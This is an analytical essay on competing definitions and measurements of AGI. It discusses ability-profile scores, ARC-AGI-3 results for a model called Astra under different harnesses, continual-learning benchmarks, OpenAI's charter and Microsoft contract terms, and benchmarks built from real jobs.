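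Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that a measure of it should penalise imbalance. Fourati calculates the generalised mean for all values of the exponent *p* from −1 to 1, then averages the results into an "area-under-the-curve" score. The paper gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58% instead of 57% because it uses an earlier total.

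| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Area-under-the-curve score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The 16% depends on an arbitrary choice. Fourati replaces scores of 0 with a tiny positive number, because a 0 would make the formula divide by zero when *p* is negative. GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 without this replacement, and a replacement a thousand times smaller would have made it 8%. The 24% also depends partly on this choice.

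Fourati's general point still holds, because a single ability can greatly affect the overall score. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30%, an improvement that the paper simulates, the arithmetic mean of its published scores would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%. Someone who relied on the geometric mean would think that AGI had suddenly come within reach.

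Fourati argues that the stricter score is also more accurate because it is close to results on harder tests. GPT-5's score of 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and two near matches could easily be coincidence.

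A second calculation in the paper shows that the score also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Over 17 standard benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a few months after GPT-5, gets an area-under-the-curve score of 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of about 72%. That is nearly three times GPT-5's score in the first calculation, but the increase doesn't measure how much more balanced AI became, because none of the 17 benchmarks tests long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Fourati accepts that no such percentage can represent progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

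The stricter rules are also a problem because their result depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 60% on auditory processing because it recognises speech well. Fourati notes that this score drops almost to 0 if a geometric mean is used within the category too, since GPT-5 scored 0 on rhythm and musical judgement. By the same method, a tone-deaf person who understands speech perfectly would score almost 0 on hearing. Letting a single zero bring down the total makes sense only for essential abilities, and no formula can determine which abilities are essential.

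### Whether one ability can stand in for another

GPT-5's scores show a *jagged profile*, meaning that its abilities are far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. People are uneven too, but rarely in this way. For example, no person as good at mathematics as GPT-5 forgets every conversation by the next day.

Averages can also hide unevenness within a single ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. They would therefore plot success against difficulty. A system that succeeds consistently on easier tasks and then fails consistently on harder ones is predictable, and they count it as more general than one whose successes are scattered. But if two systems each solve everything up to some limit, their formula gives the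 one with the higher limit a lower generality score, because its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulty. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing systems of similar strength.

Hendrycks and colleagues are torn about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. They compare a mind to an engine, which is only as good as its weakest part, yet they calculate the overall score by adding up the scores for each ability. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the individual scores alongside the total. They are firmer about workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model can seem to remember a project because its user has pasted all the files into the prompt, or seem to know a fact because it has just searched for it. They think this creates a brittle illusion of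 generality. Long prompts are expensive, strain the model's attention and fail once a job has gone on for days or weeks.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi* (2025), asks why search counts as a contortion but *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, does not. Chain of thought also uses a strong ability, writing, to make up for a weaker one, logic. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a mode that sometimes used it, while the memory tests excluded external tools. The post doubts that inefficiency can be the criterion, because training these models is itself enormously inefficient.

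*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) supports the post by comparing testing a model without its usual tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Much of what people can do depends on writing, notation and institutions, none of which are in the brain.

The objection to the ban on tools seems right, at least if the question is what a system can do. Tests can then show whether a workaround is good enough, and Hendrycks and colleagues already have them. A system with good notes could plausibly do most of their memory tasks, such as recalling a grocery list, the ending of a draft novel or a user's preferences. Current systems keep notes of this kind. If someone gave Astra these tasks over several weeks with its notes available, the persistent score of 0 might well disappear. If its notes became too long or it stopped consulting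 the right ones, that would be evidence for the complaint about contortions.

Suppose the notes turned out not to work. A person with profound amnesia who still reasons, speaks and calculates normally has roughly the profile in the worked example, with nine abilities intact and one gone. Hardly anyone would say she had lost her general intelligence, but she would lack the full range of human abilities and would struggle in any job that has to be learned. The two ways of combining scores are therefore suited to different questions. An average is a reasonable summary of how much of human ability a system has. But a single real zero refutes the claim that AI matches people across the board, even if the system is superhuman at mathematics.

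### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

Krakauer has a more basic objection to lists of this kind. In psychology, he says, "general intelligence" describes the correlations between abilities, not how many of them someone has. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, explains this pattern. In a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people's scores. Researchers still disagree about whether *g* is a real mental capacity or only a statistical summary.

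To look for the same pattern in machines, Krakauer treated language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected results for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, 19 of which had complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single factor explained 90% of the differences between these 19 models, far more than in people. Part of this is trivial, since newer models are better at everything, but the factor still explained 77% after he removed the trend over time.

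By the psychologists' standard, then, AI models have general intelligence, and to an unusual degree. But the general factor explains less of the difference between newer models. It explained 92% of the differences among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 77% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later models, which were compared on a slightly smaller set of benchmarks. Krakauer thinks that developers at first all took the same approach of building bigger models, then began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use. He concludes that AI is moving away from a single general ability and towards a collection of specialised ones, which the general factor conceals.

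There are too few models to support much of this, as Krakauer partly acknowledges. One or two unusual models in a group of seven can shift the result substantially. He found no statistically significant second factor in any group large enough to test, and a group of four models was too small to test.

His evidence that models trade one ability for another is also weaker than it looks. When he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as models gaining in one area at the expense of another. But removing a shared factor from five benchmarks that all depend on it about equally produces an average of about −0.25 by arithmetic alone, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The pattern of which benchmarks still go together may mean something, since competition mathematics pairs with advanced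 science and simple arithmetic with coding.

Even with better data, a weakening factor might not count against AGI. The factor is based on correlations, which depend on differences between models. If every model scored 100% on every test, the factor would vanish, even though each model could do everything. In Krakauer's own results, the factor weakened while average performance rose from 59% to 80%. He is right about what the word means in psychology, but the people arguing about Astra are asking how much it can do.

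His argument does expose a weakness in using human tests on machines. Because human abilities are correlated, an employer can learn a lot about a person from a short test. Someone who is excellent at mathematics and writing almost certainly remembers yesterday, so an interviewer doesn't need to check. Krakauer found that a language model's score on one text-based benchmark likewise helps predict its score on another. But none of his five benchmarks tested memory, vision or hearing, and the inference fails for those abilities. GPT-5, for example, scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage. Good results on tested abilities are therefore much weaker evidence about untested ones for a machine than for a person.

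Tests designed for people may also measure the wrong abilities. Researchers derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list from differences between people, a method that can't detect an ability all healthy adults share equally. For example, healthy adults seldom invent a court case when they can't remember one, so an intelligence test for people has little reason to check for this. The LessWrong post goes further, with the example of an AI made of four parts that are each stupid alone but together think as well as a person. The post objects that switching off parts of the system to test it would make this AI fail, and says such a test measures how well a machine fits human beliefs about minds.

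Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence, and that a definition based on matching humans has to start from what humans can do. They have also adapted the list to machines where they knew what to look for. It includes a test for hallucination, on which GPT-5 scored zero. This supports the list as a catalogue of human abilities, but it doesn't show that the ten categories are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities, or that each deserves a tenth of the total. Half of the points for speed, for example, are for things like reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. A system could do poorly on all of those and still draft contracts better than most lawyers.

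## AGI as efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks

The ten-ability score measures what a system can already do. Other definitions of AGI are based on how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for, which would make a list of abilities unnecessary.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they imagined an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action. This format can describe almost any game, job or exam. The agent's intelligence is then

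$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *E* is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that π can expect to collect in μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one that takes 20 bits about 1 in a million. Υ (upsilon) is the sum of the weighted rewards.

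Legg and Hutter needed some weighting because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes testing decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights also depend on which programming language *K* uses. Legg and Hutter expect *K* to differ little between reasonable languages, but a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

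By this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very little intelligence, because it does extremely well in one environment and badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it has tried and how much reward followed, because that program picks up simple patterns in almost every environment.

Nobody can calculate Astra's score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the definition into a practical test was not straightforward. The formula also doesn't specify what score corresponds to human-level intelligence. Even a perfect calculation would only show which of two agents was more intelligent, and someone would still have to decide what score makes an agent an AGI.

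### Skill that training data can buy

Legg and Hutter asked in passing whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult can do more. They thought that solving a hard problem immediately is a sign of experience, and that intelligence is closer to the ability to adapt quickly.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected that his field compared machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. A developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill at such a task, and that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle something new. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had.

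He published a test along with the definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the test's history. Each puzzle in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Scores rose sharply only when companies introduced models that reason before answering, in late 2024. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes.

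The foundation believes that models eventually became skilled at these puzzles too because of their training data. Its prompt gives models the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the standard ARC colour scheme. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. A developer can also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation does not say whether any company did this deliberately.

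### What a player has to do in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do, which object they control and what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Most of the games are private so that developers cannot train on them.

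The score depends on how many moves the player makes. For each completed level it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of moves the AI took. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that squaring makes exploration expensive, since an AI that tries things without a plan loses most of the credit even if it wins. Thinking is free, because only moves count. Later levels carry more weight, and a level the AI does not finish scores zero.

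The foundation tested 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so those who gave up do not affect it. Both choices set 100% above an ordinary person's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

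### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no frontier model scored above 0.5%. In September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort.

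| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and reasoning switched off beat Astra without the adapter at maximum reasoning by 34 points. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, also made in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra got 62.7%, still eight times as high.

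OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large effect in the same direction.

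Astra's two scores come from testing the same model in two different systems. The adapter is closer to what customers use, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex also retain reasoning and condense long conversations. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, which is what ARC Prize designed it for.

The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people. Someone playing an unfamiliar game remembers at move 40 why she made move 39. Under the standard conditions, she would have to forget everything after each move except what she had written down. ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions, and perhaps it should, but none of the human testers had to play under them.

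A harness can give a model too much help. In the foundation's early trials, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Its designers had seen some of the games, and the foundation concluded that much of the intelligence on display came from them. The adapter, by contrast, is a general memory feature with no strategies for the games. ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built a small maze-solving program for one game. Human testers had no such tools, so that result can't be compared with theirs.

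At maximum reasoning with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers had thought that even an AI able to win the games might need far more exploration than a person. The 99.9% run was much more expensive than human testing, however, at almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

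### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because the definition covers every such skill, no finite test can prove that a system meets it, although one clear failure can rule a system out. The scores below 1% in March were good evidence that the models of the time were not AGI in this sense. Astra's score removes that evidence but leaves open whether Astra meets the definition.

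ARC Prize gives a more practical reason for not calling Astra AGI. The games have a narrow format, rules that never involve chance, and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. The foundation said when it launched the benchmark, before Astra's result, that saturating it would not be proof of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar objection to Chollet's whole approach, arguing that it risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

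The score also leaves out a system's earlier experience, which Chollet's definition takes into account, and counts only the moves in the new game. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, Astra would need fewer moves and would look like a faster learner. The foundation warns about this kind of preparation in its paper, and it deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones so that practice helps less, but it can still help. An outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell how much of the rise since March came from better general learning and how much from practice.

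### Learning that lasts

Astra can learn a game in one sitting, but playing it does not change the model's *weights*, the internal settings that developers freeze after training. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a LessWrong post, reports that researchers often put lasting, or continual, learning first when they list what current AI lacks. It also reports that this was the first reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading companies do.

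In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that nobody can automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), goes further. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and that agents must keep learning from their own experience. He has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded a company to build such agents.

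Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it, but this risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what the model knew before. Sutton calls this "totally curable", and the LessWrong post argues that methods for updating weights may be close to working. In the meantime, developers have three main substitutes. They can leave the whole history in the model's context (the text it can see at once), have the model write notes to itself, or store records in a database and retrieve the relevant ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a model that relies on such substitutes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

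The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues with fair confidence that good enough notes and contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Astra's results give this some support, since the same frozen model went from 62.7% to nearly 100% when it got a better memory. But a game takes a person only minutes, so the result may not carry over to a job that lasts years.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test longer sequences of work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems series of related problems with a hidden pattern that a system could discover and reuse. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names and inconsistent price formats. A system that learns these conventions needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename some tables, so some of what the system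 has learned becomes wrong.

They ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems and measured the improvement as a share of the maximum possible. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. This separates learning from ability, because a strong model that learns nothing scores 0%. The best result was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its context. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and an elaborate memory system called ACE gained 8.6% and cost the most. Systems often repeated early mistakes even when feedback showed they were wrong.

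These figures show that the substitutes work to some extent and that the simplest worked best. They do not measure how far the systems were from human performance, since people would not reach the theoretical maximum either. The models were also older than Astra. The newest were Claude Opus 4.7 and others of its generation.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) used newer models and more realistic work. Professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments. Each sequence is set in a particular job, and later assignments draw on earlier ones. In one, an engineer's assistant reviews bug fixes for a computer chip, tests them, and then writes a notice to customers. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and all five in 23.3% of the sequences.

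The exam's paper presents this as evidence that sustained learning is difficult for current systems, but the scoring makes it hard to tell. When a system fails one assignment, it cannot attempt the rest of the sequence, and those assignments also count as failures. A system with a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete about 46% of all assignments and 24% of the sequences, almost exactly matching Claude Code's results. The low totals are therefore compatible with a system that usually completes the assignments it reaches, including those that build on earlier ones. Without a comparison like the one Asawa and colleagues made, we cannot tell from the totals how much of Claude Code's success came from learning.

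*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, and that retrieving old text does not guarantee better behaviour. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes ReasoningBank, a system that writes down lessons from its successes and failures, with reported gains on web and coding tasks. The paper adds that research of this kind reports success on single attempts but not whether the improvement holds up over repeated ones, which an employer would want to know. On present evidence, notes and long contexts partly substitute for learning on the job, and how far they fall short probably depends on the job.

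Solving the problem would create another one for safety researchers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses the example of a coding assistant that developers test once and then leave unchanged for months. If the assistant kept learning from its users, the system in use in June would no longer be the one that passed the tests in January. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) makes the same point about current alignment methods, many of which also assume that the model stays the same. Notes already raise a mild form of this difficulty because they change what a system does, but an inspector can read them.

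### Twenty hours of driving lessons

LeCun objects that machines need far more experience than people do to learn a task. In his reply to Musk, which NDTV (2026) quotes, he says a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still don't have a fully self-driving car. He adds that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training.

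One reply to LeCun was that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". A learner driver already knows how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what a red light means. LeCun counts the teenager's experience only from the first driving lesson, but counts all of the machine's training data. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this inconsistency by counting only from first contact with the game for both people and machines. By that measure, Astra learns faster than people do.

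If we count a lifetime of experience for both, the teenager still learns to drive from far less. Seventeen years contain about 100,000 waking hours, so billions of hours of driving data are at least ten thousand times as much. The reply therefore corrects LeCun's comparison without overturning his conclusion. This count leaves out the millions of years of evolution that shaped the teenager's brain, because nobody knows how to convert those into hours of training.

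Another reply was that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. If so, driving is a poor example of something machines cannot do. But LeCun was also asking how much training the cars needed, and a car that took billions of hours to learn to drive would support him on that point even if it drove perfectly.

How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. A system that couldn't drive could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard but not ARC Prize's, because driving is a skill humans can acquire. To test this directly, researchers could give a general system such as Astra 20 hours in a car or a good simulator, with no special training beforehand, and see whether it could pass a driving test. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games makes that experiment more interesting than it would have been a year earlier, but isn't enough to predict the result.

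## AGI as the ability to do most human work

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance, not on how a system learned. Similarly, a delivery company choosing between a driver and a self-driving van cares about which will deliver the parcels, and hardly at all about how many hours of practice either needed. Nearly every word of the definition is open to interpretation.

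### The words of the charter

A model that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct makes her more productive but doesn't do her job, so it isn't "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense. The charter doesn't specify how much supervision is too much, and managers supervise human employees too.

Requiring AI to "outperform" people sets a higher bar than Hendrycks and colleagues do, since they only require it to match people. It also leaves out price. A system that kept a firm's accounts slightly better than an accountant, at ten times her salary, would outperform her, but the firm still wouldn't use it. Todd instead asks whether you would rather hire AI than a human for almost any job. That takes price into account, but "almost any" is much more demanding than "most".

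The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work means more than half of all tasks, jobs or wages. Suppose AI could do 60% of the tasks in every job better than people but couldn't do the rest. It would outperform people at most tasks, but it couldn't do any whole job.

The plain meaning of "economically valuable work" includes nursing, plumbing and cleaning as well as office work. The three work benchmarks described below exclude physical work, so even perfect scores on them would cover only part of the definition.

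The list of valuable work also changes. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms, and machines now do most of what those people did. A self-driving tractor outperforms humans at most of the work of 1800, but nobody would call it AGI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Remote Labor Index* about calculators, which replaced the people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people moved on to. They think an AI that could do all of today's remote work, without being tuned to those particular tasks, would probably have the general skills to do new jobs too. If so, the choice of which year's jobs to use matters less, at least for work done on a computer.

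Firms can also reorganise work to suit a machine. A system that is very bad at client meetings might do all of an agency's design work if a person held the meetings and wrote the briefs. The charter leaves open whether AI would then have taken over most of the designer's job or the firm would have created a new job for a person.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. To apply it, someone would have to forecast when a system will meet this definition of AGI, which nobody has made exact.

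### When money depended on the word

Microsoft and OpenAI also needed a more exact definition, because for years their contract depended on when AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The deal excluded anything that counted as AGI, so OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain by disputing it.

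The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that an undisclosed agreement from 2023 defined AGI partly by profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the report as saying that AI systems would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and be able to generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than the ability to do "most work", but it doesn't directly measure what AI can do. If several companies sold equally capable systems, competition could keep profits low even after AI had learned to do every job.

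In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement so that an independent expert panel must now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Their revenue-sharing agreement lasts until the panel verifies AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end then or in 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft keeps its rights to the models until 2032, whether or not AGI has been verified.

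The terms announced on 27 April 2026 no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, and its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 20% and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who was glad to be free of "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

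Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the world to the AGI era a little over four months later. Under the previous autumn's terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended the payments. By September, nothing in the published terms with Microsoft depended on such a declaration.

### Three tests made from real jobs

OpenAI's own attempt to measure economically valuable work is a benchmark called *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. These are the highest-earning occupations with mainly digital work in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each consisting of a request, any reference files and a finished product. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

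Other experts in the same occupation graded each model on a subset of 220 tasks by comparing its work with the human professional's, without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, because some models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of October 2025, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly, so that figure almost certainly understates what the models of late 2026 can do.

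The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers, along with the original briefs and files, and assembled 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. The projects took people 29 hours on average and are worth about $144,000 in total. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

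At launch, also in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rapid rise since then, to 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.) These results predate Astra.

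In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more kinds of work and avoid using human graders. More than 250 experts supplied projects they had completed, from 55 fields. The agent gets a virtual computer with the relevant software, and a program scores the files the agent produces. One task is to move a running cheetah into a video of a different race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Many tasks have a gate, a requirement the agent must meet to score anything. For example, a machining plan scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something.

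The best system in June, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. No system fully passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. This second result is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks, because the difficulty tiers seem to reflect what agents could already do, and tasks that most agents fail will produce scores near zero.

| Test | Unit of work | Who grades it | Best result | Model and date |
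| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | One deliverable, about 7 hours | Experts, blind | 47.6% wins or ties | Claude Opus 4.1, October 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance project, about 29 hours | Evaluators acting as the client | 15.8% accepted | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Expert's project, hours to weeks | Mostly fixed scripts | 24.0% fully passed | GPT-5.5, June 2026 |

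The AGI Society repeats OpenAI's figure of 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam but doesn't say which of the benchmark's two scores it is. One is the share of tasks an agent passes completely, and the other is an average that gives credit for partial success. If 59.3% is the share passed completely, it is well over twice GPT-5.5's result. If it is the average, the gain is smaller, since GPT-5.5 already averaged about 42% across the three tiers. Either would be a large improvement in three months, but only the first would mean that Astra completes most of the tasks.

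### Why the scores differ so much

By October 2025, GDPval had reported that AI was close to matching professionals, while the Remote Labor Index had reported that it could do almost none of their work. Part of the gap comes from task length. The average freelance project in the Remote Labor Index takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. If a project consisted of four such tasks and an agent had an even chance of getting each one right, it would get all four right only about 6% of the time. But length can't explain the whole gap, because half of the freelance projects take less than 11.5 hours.

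The kind of work matters too. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which suit language models. Much of the freelance work, by contrast, has to look or sound right. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Nearly 18% of deliverables had corrupted files. Many failures happened because agents couldn't check their work by looking at it. Khoja and Hiscott found the same weakness in vision behind several of GPT-5's low scores.

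The graders also answer different questions. An expert choosing between two reports may prefer the AI's even if both have faults. A client needs work they can use, so one corrupted file can make an otherwise good project unacceptable. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also know which version is the freelancer's, which could make them harsher towards the AI, although an unbiased evaluator would also reject an eight-second video.

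How Fable 5 compares with GPT-5.5 depends heavily on which projects are tested. Its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was two and a half times GPT-5.5's, but on Agents' Last Exam the best system using Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 24.0%. Neither benchmark's results can represent "most economically valuable work" in general.

All three tests also make the work easier than it would be in an ordinary job, where much of the effort goes into finding out what the boss wants, which files are current and whom to ask. GDPval puts all of that in the prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they got less context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect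 AI systems that do better on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark to be more useful in practice. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

The low scores are therefore strong evidence that the systems tested did not meet the charter definition, but high scores from later systems would be weaker evidence that those systems meet it.

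### How long a task can be

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models are usually less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, called the model's 50% *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

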